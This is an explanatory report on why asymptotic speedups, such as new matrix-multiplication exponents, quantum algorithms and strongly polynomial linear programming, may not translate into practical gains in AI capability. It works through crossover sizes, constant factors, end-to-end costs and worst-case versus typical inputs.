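# When faster algorithms on paper do not make AI more capable: how to judge an asymptotic speedup

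## What an asymptotic speedup promises and what it leaves out

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem, and computer scientists compare algorithms by how many steps each one takes as problems get larger. An asymptotic speedup is a proof that one algorithm's step count grows more slowly than another's, so that it needs fewer steps once problems are large enough. Researchers have found such speedups for sorting, multiplication and many tasks on quantum computers. Training and running an AI system also takes a very large amount of computation. This report is about how much more capable we should expect AI to become when a proof shows that a task takes far fewer steps than before.

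Some scenarios for AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it, depend on AI systems finding better algorithms. *AI 2027*, for example, predicts that self-improving systems will reach superintelligence within a few years. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, writes that whether this could happen may depend on a series of rapid algorithmic advances. Forecasters who read about a dramatic new theorem therefore have to decide whether it is the kind of advance these scenarios depend on.

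### Growth rates

Here n is the size of a problem, such as the number of names in a list. Finding a name in an alphabetical list by repeated halving takes about log n steps. Reading the whole list takes n steps, and comparing every name with every other takes on the order of n^2. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices (square grids of numbers) takes about n^3. The gaps between these step counts are small for small problems but become enormous as n grows. Logarithms in the table are base 2.

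| Growth rate | Steps at n = 1,000 | Steps at n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| log n | about 10 | about 20 |
| n | 1,000 | 1 million |
| n^2 | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| n^3 | 1 billion | 1 billion billion |

On a machine that performs a billion steps a second, the n^3 method finishes the smaller problem in one second and needs about 32 years for the larger one. The n^2 method needs about 17 minutes for the larger problem.

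Theorists write growth rates in big-O notation. *Quantum algorithms* (Dalzell, McArdle and colleagues, 2023), a survey of possible uses for quantum computers, gives the standard definition, in which f(n) = O(g(n)) if there are constants c and n₀ such that f(n) ≤ c·g(n) whenever n ≥ n₀. An algorithm that takes 50n^2 + 3,000n steps is therefore O(n^2), since it takes at most 51n^2 steps when n ≥ 3,000. Ω(g(n)) means that the number of steps grows at least as fast as g(n), and Θ(g(n)) means that it grows at the same rate.

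The constant c in the definition can be any number, so a method that takes n^2 steps and one that takes a billion times n^2 steps are both O(n^2). The threshold n₀ can also be any number, and the definition doesn't limit the number of steps for inputs smaller than n₀. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) lists a common criticism of complexity theory, that an asymptotic statement need not logically imply anything about the finite sizes people care about, such as n = 10,000.

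Theorists nonetheless rely on growth rates, and the distinction they draw most firmly is between polynomial and exponential running time. A polynomial running time grows like n raised to a fixed power, while an exponential one has n in the exponent, as in 2^n. At n = 100, n^3 is a million and 2^n is about 10^30. Aaronson concedes that the distinction can mislead, since an algorithm taking 1.00000001^n steps would be much faster in practice than one taking n^10000. But such growth rates rarely occur, and polynomial running time has coincided with practical efficiency often enough that theorists treat the two as the same.

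"Polynomial" and "exponential" also describe the size of a speedup, but with a different meaning. Suppose the old method takes C(n) steps and the new one takes Q(n). Dalzell and colleagues call the speedup polynomial, of degree d, if Q grows no faster than the d-th root of C, and exponential if Q grows no faster than the logarithm of C. Among their examples, going from 2n^3 steps to 3n is a cubic speedup, and going from 2^(n/1000) steps to 10n is an exponential one.

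In those two examples, the speedup with the stronger label needs a larger problem before it helps. The cubic speedup saves steps from n = 2 onward. In the exponential case, the old method takes fewer steps until n reaches about 17,400. That figure is the crossover size, the problem size above which the asymptotically faster algorithm takes fewer steps.

Crossover sizes often depend on the constant factor, the multiplier on an algorithm's running time that a growth rate leaves out. An algorithm that takes a million times n steps is faster than one that takes n^2 steps only when n exceeds 1,000,000. Lipton (2010), in *Galactic Algorithms*, popularised the term "galactic algorithm" for one whose crossover size is beyond any problem that people solve. Lipton quotes the computer scientist David Johnson on a family of graph algorithms whose constants are so large that, for any graph that would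 fit into the known universe, one would prefer a method whose running time grows as the 70th power of the graph's size. Lipton still defends such algorithms, pointing out that later algorithms that people do run often use their techniques.

### What a proof covers

An algorithm with a proved step count gives an upper bound on the number of steps a problem needs. A lower bound is a proof that no algorithm, including any not yet discovered, can solve the problem in fewer than a given number of steps. Matrix multiplication now has both. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) explains the AI company OpenAI's proof that about n^(9/4) operations are enough, and *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the matching lower bound that followed.

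Most announced speedups compare a proved upper bound for the new method with the best old method found so far, which somebody may later improve. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (Kammerlander, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of problems on which quantum computers might do well, calls these baselines "moving targets".

Step counts also depend on which input of a given size the algorithm receives. Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, illustrates this with two ways of sorting a list. MergeSort takes on the order of n log n steps for any list. InsertionSort takes on the order of n^2 steps in general, but only n if the list is already in order. Ignoring constant factors, MergeSort sorts a million entries in about 20 million steps, while InsertionSort takes a trillion in general and a million if they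 are already in order. MergeSort is better under worst-case analysis, which compares algorithms on their slowest inputs, but someone whose lists usually arrive in order would do better with InsertionSort.

Roughgarden stresses that users can rely on a worst-case guarantee without knowing what inputs they will face. But the guarantee accurately predicts running time only if the algorithm takes about as long on every input of the same size. Estimating the typical running time instead requires some account of what typical inputs are, which Kammerlander and colleagues consider essential for applications. They write that a strong worst-case result may not carry over to the inputs people have, and that an average-case result is meaningful only if its assumed mix of inputs represents those well.

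### Quantum computers and the whole cost

Much of the best evidence on how speedups perform in practice comes from quantum computing. An ordinary ("classical") bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer, can be in a superposition of both, described by two numbers called amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1. A set of n qubits has 2^n amplitudes, one for every string of n bits, so 30 qubits have more than a billion. A quantum algorithm applies a sequence of operations, called gates, that change the amplitudes together, and ends with a measurement. The measurement produces a single random string of n bits without revealing the amplitudes, and the probability of each string is the squared magnitude of its amplitude. The designer tries to choose gates that give the useful strings a high probability.

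Factoring suits a quantum computer well because the input is one number, the output is a few smaller ones, and anyone can check the answer by multiplying. Peter Shor's 1994 factoring algorithm is arguably still the cleanest example of a large quantum speedup for a problem of practical importance, according to Dalzell and colleagues.

Tasks that start from large amounts of ordinary data are more difficult. Suppose a billion numbers must be stored in the amplitudes of 30 qubits. Unless the numbers have some special structure, loading them takes on the order of a billion steps, and Kammerlander and colleagues warn that the asymptotic advantage may then disappear. Reading out the result can be a problem too. Each run returns only 30 bits, so recovering all billion entries takes a great many runs, although a single summary figure may need only a few.

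For this reason, specialists distinguish the cost of an algorithm's core from its end-to-end cost, the whole cost from raw input to usable answer, including loading data and reading out results. Herrero Gómez, Jimeno Morenilla and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Quantum Speedup Survive End-to-End?*, write this cost as a formula. Without its overhead factors, it comes to:

end-to-end cost = number of runs × (data access + core computation + measurement)

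A speedup theorem usually concerns the core computation. If a new method cuts the core from n steps to log n but loading the data still takes n steps, then at n = 1,000,000 the core falls from a million steps to about 20, but each run still takes more than a million. Kammerlander and colleagues note that modern classical computers also often spend more time moving data than doing arithmetic.

### From a theorem to a capability gain

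Saved steps must still be converted into a unit that bears on AI capability, usually effective compute. This is physical training compute (the number of operations spent on training a model) multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Josephson uses a closely related measure, the compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 2 means that a new method reaches the same training loss, a measure of prediction error, with half the compute. A training run of 10^25 operations with the new method then gives the result that 2 × 10^25 operations would have given with the old one.

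A theorem about step counts does not come with a figure of this kind. To get one, a reader has to put the speedup through six checks, and each of them can take away some or all of the gain:

1. Problem size comes first, because a crossover size above any problem that people solve removes the whole practical benefit.
2. The inputs that people have may be easier than the worst case, and an older method that already handles them quickly leaves the new one little to save.
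3. Loading data and reading out answers can cost so much that even an exponential speedup in the core makes little difference end to end.
4. A stronger classical rival can narrow the gap, and according to *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (2026), classical algorithms inspired by quantum ones have reduced many exponential advantages to polynomial ones.
5. Quantum hardware adds the overhead of error correction, which uses many unreliable qubits to make one reliable qubit, and this can consume a modest speedup entirely.
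6. The share of an AI system's work that the speedup touches sets a ceiling, since making an operation free saves only a tenth of the running time if the operation accounted for a tenth of it.

The first two checks and the last apply to any algorithm, while the fifth applies only to quantum ones. Announcements rarely give all the figures a reader would need. Dalzell and colleagues, who surveyed the field up to about mid-2024, found that the literature generally lacked fully end-to-end analyses of concrete quantum applications. They suggest this is partly because researchers tend to start with a fast algorithm and look for a task that suits it, which may not be the task users most need done.

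## Finding the problem size at which the faster method wins

Matrix multiplication is a good problem for learning the check on size. Neural networks spend much of their computing time multiplying matrices, and theorists have been finding asymptotically faster ways to do it since 1969. The schoolbook method also takes the same number of steps for every pair of n-by-n matrices, whereas the running time of linear programming methods can depend heavily on the input.

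### The crossover formula

Suppose the old method takes A·n^a steps and the new one takes B·n^b, where b is smaller than a. The two take equally long when A·n^a = B·n^b. Dividing both sides by A·n^b gives n^(a−b) = B/A, so the crossover size is

n* = (B/A)^(1/(a−b))

The ratio B/A is the new method's starting penalty, and a − b is the gap between the exponents. The crossover size is the penalty raised to the power 1/(a − b), so halving the gap squares the crossover size.

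| Penalty B/A | Gap of 1 | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | about 1,000 | about 10^30 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 10 billion | 10^100 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10^20 | 10^200 |

With a penalty of 10 and a gap of 0.5, the new method is faster on matrices with more than 100 rows. With the same penalty and a gap of 0.01, the matrix would need more rows than there are atoms in the visible universe (roughly 10^80). Better programming doesn't help much at this smaller gap, since cutting the penalty from 100 to 2 still leaves a crossover size of about 10^30 rows.

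### Strassen's seven products

In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found the first method that beats n^3. It starts by cutting each matrix into four blocks of half the size. The blocks of the first matrix are A11 and A12 on top and A21 and A22 below, with the same labels for the second matrix B and the answer C. By the schoolbook rule, the top right block of the answer is C12 = A11·B12 + A12·B22. Each of the four blocks takes two products, which makes eight. Strassen's method takes seven:

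| Products | Blocks of the answer |
|---|---|
| M1 = (A11 + A22)·(B11 + B22) | C11 = M1 + M4 − M5 + M7 |
| M2 = (A21 + A22)·B11 | C12 = M3 + M5 |
| M3 = A11·(B12 − B22) | C21 = M2 + M4 |
| M4 = A22·(B21 − B11) | C22 = M1 − M2 + M3 + M6 |
| M5 = (A11 + A12)·B22 | |
| M6 = (A21 − A11)·(B11 + B12) | |
| M7 = (A12 − A22)·(B21 + B22) | |

Expanding M3 + M5 gives A11·B12 − A11·B22 + A11·B22 + A12·B22. The two middle terms cancel, leaving C12. The method uses one fewer multiplication than the schoolbook rule, but it needs 18 additions and subtractions of blocks instead of four. According to Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal*, Shmuel Winograd showed two years later that seven multiplications is the minimum for 2-by-2 matrices.

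The seven products are themselves matrix multiplications, so the same trick works on each of them. If T(n) is the number of steps for n-by-n matrices, then

T(n) = 7·T(n/2) + 18·(n/2)^2

Each halving multiplies the number of products by seven, and reaching single numbers takes log₂ n halvings. The total is therefore 7^(log₂ n) = n^(log₂ 7), or about n^2.81, multiplications. The additions affect only the constant factor.

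Additions affect the crossover. The schoolbook method takes n^3 multiplications and n^3 − n^2 additions, or 2n^3 − n^2 operations in all. Using Strassen's trick once, and the schoolbook method for the seven half-size products, takes 1.75n^3 + 2.75n^2 operations, which is fewer when n is above 15. At n = 16 the saving is 64 operations out of 7,936, and for very large matrices it approaches one eighth. A later variant by Winograd needs 15 additions of half-size matrices instead of Strassen's 18, which lowers the threshold to 12.

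Applying Strassen's trick all the way down to single numbers is worse. The total is then 7n^2.81 − 6n^2 operations, so the penalty against the schoolbook method is about 7/2. The exponents differ by 0.193, so the formula gives a crossover size of about 670. Programs therefore use Strassen's method for the first level or two and then switch to the schoolbook method.

### What happens on real hardware

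These counts give every operation the same weight, but on a real chip the extra additions take far longer than you would expect from their number. When a chip multiplies two large blocks, it can use each number many times after fetching it from memory. Adding two blocks involves much more memory traffic per operation, because the chip has to fetch two numbers and write one back for each addition.

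Recent AI chips working with 16-bit numbers can do about 500 arithmetic operations in the time it takes to move one number. The 18 block additions move 13.5n^2 numbers, which takes as long as 6,750n^2 operations. One level of Strassen's method saves about n^3/4 operations, so it breaks even at roughly n = 27,000, instead of the 15 found by counting only arithmetic. Programmers can greatly reduce this size by doing the additions while the chip is already loading the numbers for the products.

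Rounding is another difficulty. The term A11·B22 appears in both M3 and M5 and should cancel when C12 is calculated. If the term is much larger than C12, the rounding errors left after the cancellation may be larger than C12 itself. The risk is greater on AI chips, which often use 16-bit or even shorter numbers that hold few digits.

*Asymptotically faster matrix-multiplication algorithms*, a discussion among users of the programming language Julia, gives similar reasons why the method has probably never been added to a commonly used library. It needs extra storage, helps less with tall or wide matrices, and has weaker guarantees of numerical stability.

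People do use the faster method to multiply very large matrices. On ordinary processors, one level of recursion typically gives a speedup of about 10% for matrices with about 10,000 rows, a size found in large language models. The best recent figures for graphics chips (GPUs), which do most AI work, come from *Compiling Strassen-like Matrix Multiplication Algorithms to Fast CUDA Kernels* (2026). Its software, SubCuber, was up to 12% faster than the chipmaker Nvidia's own libraries with one level of recursion and up to 22% faster with two. If only the multiplications took time, the maximum gains would be 14% and 31%. SubCuber made matrix multiplication up to 16% faster when language models such as LLaMA-3 405B were answering queries.

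So some of the matrices that AI systems multiply are large enough for Strassen's method to be faster, but the measured gains are best cases. *FMM-class GEMM kernels for NVIDIA tensor cores*, a page promoting software of this kind, says that the same program can be faster for one combination of chip, number format and matrix shape and slower for a similar one. It also reports that Nvidia takes one to three years to tune its library for each new number format, and that fast methods outperform the library in the meantime. If that's right, some of the measured advantage is temporary.

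### From 2.81 to 9/4

Strassen's approach works for other block sizes too. If a scheme multiplies v-by-v matrices of blocks using r block products, applying it recursively gives a method with exponent log r / log v. In Strassen's scheme, v is 2 and r is 7. Theorists have spent more than fifty years looking for schemes with a lower exponent.

*A Refined Laser Method and Faster Matrix Multiplication* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2024) defines the best possible exponent, ω (omega), as the smallest number for which n^(ω+ε) operations are enough to multiply two n×n matrices, for every ε above zero. The definition includes ε because there may be no single algorithm that achieves ω, only a series of algorithms that get closer to it, usually with larger and larger blocks. The exponent can't be below 2, since any method has to write down n^2 entries.

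| Date | Upper bound on ω | Basis of the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 2.81 | Strassen's seven products |
| 1981 | 2.52 | Schemes that compute several separate products together |
| 1986 | 2.48 | Strassen's "laser method" |
| 1987 | 2.376 | A new starting identity by Coppersmith and Winograd |
| 2020 | 2.37286 | A refined laser method |
| January 2024 | 2.371552 | Less waste in the laser method |
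| August 2026 | 2.371177 | Computer optimisation with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system |
| September 2026 | 2.258 | OpenAI's method based on multiplying polynomials |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | A stronger version of OpenAI's method |

Between 1987 and August 2026, the exponent for matrix multiplication fell by less than 0.005. At n = 10,000, that would have reduced the number of operations by less than 5% even if the constant factors had stayed the same, which they did not. Nobody intended these algorithms for use. "We never run the method," Renfei Zhou, who worked on two of the improvements, told Quanta Magazine.

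*Improving the Leading Constant of Matrix Multiplication* (Alman and Yu, 2024) explains where the large constants come from. With the usual recursion, the constant factor of a scheme for v-by-v blocks grows in proportion to v^2. At the time, the smallest known scheme with a better exponent than Strassen's used 12-by-12 blocks and 1,040 products. Going from Strassen's 2-by-2 blocks to 12-by-12 blocks lowers the exponent by about 0.01 and raises the constant about 36 times. According to the crossover formula, the larger scheme is faster only for matrices with more than 4 × 10^155 rows.

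Alman and Yu call this a heuristic argument, and the exact figure means little because it is so sensitive to the size of the gap. Using the more precise gap of about 0.0117 instead of 0.01 lowers the crossover size by 22 orders of magnitude, to about 10^133, without making the algorithm any more useful. Alman and Yu also calculate that, with the approach based on Coppersmith and Winograd's identity, even an exponent below 2.5 requires blocks with substantially more rows than there are atoms in the visible universe.

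In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI arrived at an exact value for ω. Its preprint of 2 October proved that ω is at most 9/4, and several outside researchers have since proved the same bound in different ways. A second preprint, on 24 November, proved that ω is also at least 9/4, and OpenAI formalised this value in the proof checker Lean. Many researchers had expected ω to be 2. As Maier describes it, the November proof works by contradiction. If some algorithm beat 9/4 by a fixed margin, one could use it repeatedly to shrink a kind of computing network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. Enough rounds of shrinking would make the network smaller than the minimum size set by a separate theorem.

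### How an algorithm comes to be galactic

OpenAI's October proof showed that algorithms with exponents close to 9/4 exist, but it didn't construct them. Explicit versions followed within weeks, including those in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026). An outline of Pass's construction shows where the size comes from.

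It begins with polynomials, expressions such as 3 + 2z + z^2. Suppose we want to multiply one polynomial A by each of P1, P2 and so on up to P(c+1), where c is a whole number that we choose. Done separately, this takes c + 1 multiplications. Pass instead combines neighbours into c new polynomials,

E1 = P1 − z·P2, E2 = P2 − z·P3, and so on up to Ec,

and multiplies each of these by A. The next step is to add up the results, after multiplying the second by z, the third by z^2 and so on. Nearly everything cancels, which leaves

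A·P1 − z^c·A·P(c+1)

If c is large enough, the two remaining terms involve different powers of z, so we can read off A·P1. Subtracting it from A·E1 gives A·P2, and we can then find the other products in turn. This gives us c + 1 products from c multiplications.

This saves nothing overall, because each E is one coefficient longer than the P's it came from. But the two remaining terms have a run of unused powers of z between them, and Pass fits part of one more product, A·Q, into that gap without making the E's any longer. This gives c + 2 outputs from c multiplications, though one output is only a partial product, and it saves more work than the extra length adds.

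The gain from one such step is small, so Pass repeats it with many separate variables in place of the single z. With 2d variables the gain is roughly ((c+2)/c)^(2d). Further steps turn the polynomial products into a scheme for v-by-v blocks, to which recursion applies exactly as in Strassen's method. For a given c, the construction can reach any exponent above

(3/2) · log(1 + 3/(c−1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

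The lower logarithm comes from the gain in outputs and the upper one from the growth in the length of the polynomials.

| c | Outputs per multiplication | Growth in length per round | Exponent threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.67 | 2.50 | 2.69 |
| 10 | 1.20 | 1.33 | 2.37 |
| 100 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 2.26 |

At c = 2 the threshold is exactly 3, the schoolbook exponent. At c = 3 it is lower than Strassen's exponent, and it approaches 9/4 as c increases.

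The number of variables also increases. The construction loses a fixed factor of 64 in every round, plus another factor that depends on d, and the accumulated gain has to outweigh these losses. For c = 10 and a target exponent of 2.5, the inequality in Pass's proof first holds at d = 344. The blocks of the resulting scheme then form a grid with more than 10^1500 rows, and a matrix must be at least that large to fill the grid once. For c = 100 and the same target, each step gains only 2% and d has to be about 2,260. The proof needs only that some d works, so a version designed to keep the blocks small could probably do much better. It would still be far from practical, and Pass describes the algorithm as "galactic" because its hidden constants are enormous.

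Whole-number multiplication also has a galactic algorithm. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Strassen found a method for multiplying n-bit numbers in on the order of n · log n · log log n steps. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven removed the log log n factor in a 2021 paper, giving the n · log n method that theorists had long hoped for. Their proof, as written, applies to numbers of at least 2^(1729^12) bits, and they did not try to lower that figure.

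The possible gain here is small. For numbers a billion bits long, log log n is about 5, so the new method would be about five times faster if it had no penalty. With a penalty of 10, it would be faster only when log log n exceeds 10, which requires numbers with more than 2^1024 (about 10^308) bits.

### What the lower bound rules out

The main theorem of OpenAI's November preprint also states that, for every n of at least 2, any algorithm built from ordinary arithmetic needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions to multiply two n × n matrices, even if additions are not counted. Maier points out that the Lean version covers the exponent but not this formula, so the formula is less certain than the exponent. At n = 10,000 the bound is 5 × 10^8, compared with 10^12 for the schoolbook method. If it is right, no future algorithm of this kind can reduce the number of multiplications by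 more than a factor of 2,000 at that size. For n = 1,000 the limit is a factor of about 360.

At practical sizes, the new lower bound adds less to what theorists already knew than its exponent suggests. Maier mentions an earlier lower bound by Markus Bläser of about 2.5n^2 products. The crossover formula also works for lower bounds. The new bound's constant is one-fifth of Bläser's and its exponent is 0.25 larger, so it is the stronger bound only above n = 625. At n = 10,000 it is just twice the old one.

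The factor of 2,000 comes from a lower bound, so it is a limit on what an algorithm could save, not a forecast. The bound doesn't show that any algorithm comes close to that limit for matrices of 10,000 rows, and the measured gains so far are 10% to 20%. It also leaves out additions and data movement, which already cancel much of the saving in Strassen's method. I expect both to matter more, if anything, for schemes that combine hundreds of blocks at a time.

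Lower bounds are more useful for rejecting claims. A claim to multiply 10,000-row matrices exactly with 10,000 times fewer multiplications is false, because even Bläser's bound requires 2.5 times as many as claimed. Neither bound applies to methods that give approximate answers, or to a neural network redesigned to replace matrix multiplication with an operation that needs less computation.

### Reasons to expect more

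The constants may come down, because Alman and Yu prove that any scheme for v-by-v blocks can be run with a constant that grows more slowly than any fixed power of v, where the usual recursion gives v^2. They don't claim a practical algorithm, but they are optimistic that some of the theoretical techniques will become useful in practice. One obstacle they could not remove is that Coppersmith and Winograd's approach relies on large sets of whole numbers in which no three are evenly spaced, and such sets become dense enough only at enormous sizes. Pass's construction doesn't use these sets, but the theorem on constants covers only matrices larger than the scheme's own blocks, so it offers no benefit for a grid of 10^1500 rows.

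For the 12-by-12 scheme, reducing the penalty against Strassen's method from 36 to 2 would still leave a crossover size of around 10^26. To win at 3,500 rows, the scheme would need a penalty of about 1.1. There may be some hope of reducing it that far. Alman and Yu cite work by Hadas and Schwartz on a 1978 scheme with 70-by-70 blocks, whose special structure allows a leading constant of only 2, in exchange for larger constants on some lower-order terms.

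Other researchers look for small schemes that people could write down and run. According to *Exploiting the Structure in Tensor Decompositions* (2026), most research on practical algorithms now focuses on these schemes, because the approximate methods behind every exponent record since 1979 need either unreasonable precision or very large constants. In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor, an AI system that treats the search for a scheme as a game, found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices with 47 multiplications, where two levels of Strassen's method take 49. As *Will Strassen's Matrix Mult Alg ever be practical?* (2022) notes, this scheme works only in arithmetic where the only numbers are 0 and 1 and 1 + 1 = 0, so it can't be used for the numbers in a neural network.

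In 2025, AlphaEvolve found a scheme for multiplying 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. The complex coefficients are a drawback for real matrices, because one complex multiplication takes three or four real ones. *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Moran, Schwartz and Yuan, 2026) studies how to convert such schemes to rational coefficients. Even then, using 48 multiplications instead of 49 saves only about 2% for every two levels of recursion, and extra additions could easily cancel that saving.

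Computer search has also become much faster. *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over 𝔽₂* (Medley, Gokul and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that ran more than a billion steps per second on one GPU. It found a scheme for 7-by-7 matrices with 245 multiplications, three fewer than the previous record. Like AlphaTensor's scheme, this one works in arithmetic modulo 2. Its exponent is about 2.83, slightly worse than Strassen's, so a record for one block size need not be an improvement for large matrices.

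Weinstein (2026) writes in *Will fast matrix multiplication ever be practical?* that the faster methods have reshaped the theory of computing but still have trouble beating the standard ones in ordinary use. This assessment dates from May, before the exponent fell to 9/4, and the new algorithms give no reason to change it yet. A small explicit scheme with rational coefficients, few additions and a measured running time on a GPU would be a better reason to change it than another improvement in the exponent.

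## Checking worst-case proofs against the inputs people have

Many algorithms, unlike Strassen's, take far longer on some inputs than on others, so a theorem about the slowest inputs may have little bearing on the ones people have. In linear programming, which companies use to plan production and transport, the simplex method takes exponential time in the worst case, yet it solves real problems much faster than the ellipsoid method, which is guaranteed to run in polynomial time.

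### Linear programs and the simplex method

A linear program asks for the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum, subject to limits on other weighted sums. Suppose a bakery earns $5 on a tray of pastries and $4 on a tray of bread. Pastries take 2 kg of flour per tray and bread takes 1 kg, and the bakery has 10 kg. Each tray needs an hour in the oven, which is free for seven hours, and customers will buy at most four trays of pastries. With x trays of pastries and y trays of bread, the problem is to

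maximise 5x + 4y, subject to 2x + y ≤ 10, x + y ≤ 7, x ≤ 4, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0

On a graph, the plans that meet all five limits form a region with five corners.

| Corner (x, y) | Profit |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | $0 |
| (4, 0) | $20 |
| (4, 2) | $28 |
| (3, 4) | $31 |
| (0, 7) | $28 |

Plans with equal profit lie on a straight line. If you slide that line towards higher profits, the last part of the region it touches includes a corner, so you only need to search the corners. George Dantzig's simplex method, from 1947, starts at one corner and keeps moving along an edge to a more profitable corner. Here it can go from (0, 0) to (4, 0), (4, 2) and then (3, 4), where it stops because both neighbouring corners earn less.

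The first substantial use of the method was a diet problem with 77 variables, which took 120 person-days of calculation (Bixby, 2012, *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*). By 2012, people were routinely solving problems with several hundred thousand variables and constraints.

Moving from corner to corner can be slow because a region can have a huge number of corners. A cube in d dimensions has 2^d, and in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty tilted the sides of such cubes so that Dantzig's rule for choosing the next edge leads through every corner. In the two-variable version, the aim is to maximise y subject to 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and 0.1x ≤ y ≤ 1 − 0.1x. The path goes through all four corners, (0, 0), (1, 0.1), (1, 0.9) and (0, 1), with y rising at every move, although the first corner is right next to the last. Each further variable doubles the number of corners on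 the path. With 50 variables there are about 10^15, which would take 36 years at a million moves a second. But on problems from industry, the number of moves is usually only a few times the number of constraints.

### Two polynomial methods with different fates

In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that the ellipsoid method solves linear programs in polynomial time. The method surrounds the possible solutions with an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, and tests its centre. If the centre violates a constraint, all the solutions lie on one side of it, so the method draws a smaller ellipsoid around that half and repeats. With 1,000 variables, each step shrinks the volume by only about 0.05%, so halving the volume takes about 1,400 steps. The method is nearly as slow on ordinary problems as its worst-case bound suggests. Bixby writes that people quickly stopped using it for practical computation.

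Narendra Karmarkar's 1984 method had a much better polynomial bound and was also practical. It moves through the inside of the region instead of along its edges. Researchers soon noticed that it resembled an older idea, the logarithmic barrier, which for the bakery means maximising

5x + 4y + μ·[log x + log y + log(10 − 2x − y) + log(7 − x − y) + log(4 − x)]

Each logarithm falls towards minus infinity as a plan approaches one of the limits, which keeps the search inside those limits. As the program reduces the weight μ towards zero, the best point moves towards the corner (3, 4). Programs based on this idea usually need only a few dozen steps, though each step solves a large system of equations.

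The practical benefit was not immediate. According to Bixby, AT&T's attempt to sell a system based on Karmarkar's method largely failed, and the leading barrier program of the time became generally available only around 1991. Competition from the new method also revived work on the simplex method. Both are still in use, and Google's guide to its solvers describes barrier methods as having a polynomial-time guarantee and performing reliably in practice.

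### Why the simplex method is usually fast

In 2001 Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained much of the simplex method's speed with smoothed analysis. An adversary chooses the worst possible input, and then small random errors change every number in it. The smoothed cost is the expected running time after these changes, for the worst choice the adversary could have made:

smoothed cost = maximum over inputs A of the average of T(A + σG)

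Here T is the running time, G is a set of random numbers and σ is the size of the errors. When σ is zero, this is ordinary worst-case analysis, and when σ is very large, the input is almost entirely random.

Small errors matter because Klee and Minty's cubes depend on tiny differences. In a 50-variable version of the cube above, the first move on the long path improves the objective by only 10^−49. Random errors of 1% would destroy the path. Real data contain measurement errors, so an input that is slow only when its numbers are exact is unlikely to turn up in practice.

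Spielman and Teng proved that the smoothed cost is polynomial, but their bound was far too high to predict running times. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize* (2025) explains that it included a term raised to the power of 30. That term is 1/σ, so errors of 1% (σ = 0.01) contribute a factor of 10^60. In 2025 Eleon Bach and Sophie Huiberts lowered the exponent to one half, which reduces the factor to 10.

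The model still does not fully describe real inputs. Most of the coefficients in a large industrial problem are exactly zero, because each constraint involves only a few variables, and the model's random errors would turn those zeros into other numbers. But solvers also deliberately perturb the limits or costs by small amounts. Huiberts describes this practice in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* and reports a recent proof that simplex methods with perturbed limits run in polynomial time.

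### The November 2026 theorems

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI published solutions to two famous problems in linear programming. One is a strongly polynomial algorithm, meaning that the number of arithmetic operations is at most a polynomial in the number of variables and constraints, however many digits the data have. Khachiyan's method is only weakly polynomial, because its bound also grows with the number of digits. If the bakery had 10.00000731 kg of flour instead of 10, the problem would still have two variables and five constraints, but Khachiyan's bound would be higher.

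Whether such an algorithm exists was the ninth problem on the mathematician Stephen Smale's list of great open problems. *A strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs with at most two nonzero…* (2024) had settled the special case in which each constraint has at most two variables, or each variable appears in at most two constraints. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that OpenAI's algorithm is deterministic and the proof is 58 pages long.

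The new algorithm's strongly polynomial bound isn't enough to justify Faisal's description of it as a faster way to solve linear programs. The theorem removes the dependence on the number of digits in the input, but most solvers use numbers with a fixed length of about 16 digits, so they have little to gain. The new algorithm would also have to compete with barrier methods that finish in a few dozen steps. Running times on real problems would be better evidence of a practical gain than the theorem is.

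OpenAI also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns the distance between corners. In 1957 Warren Hirsch asked whether any two corners of a region are always connected by a path of at most n − d edges, where n is the number of sides and d the number of dimensions. The bakery's region has five sides and two dimensions, so Hirsch's limit is three edges, though two are always enough. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but it exceeded the limit by only 5%. The polynomial version replaced the limit n − d with some polynomial in n and d.

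If that version had been true, some rule for choosing edges might have made the simplex method run in polynomial time. OpenAI constructed regions in which the distance between some corners grows faster than any polynomial, so no rule can guarantee polynomial time for a method that visits only exact corners.

Huiberts thinks the practical relevance is limited. An AI system told Huiberts that the smallest region in the construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions, so this impossibility result is as galactic as any algorithm in the previous section. Huiberts considers it more important that real simplex programs use many special tricks and don't move only between exact corners. Kalai, who ran an open online project on the conjecture in 2010, describes the two results as "big progress on linear programming" in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026). They can be major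 advances in theory without changing how fast solvers run.

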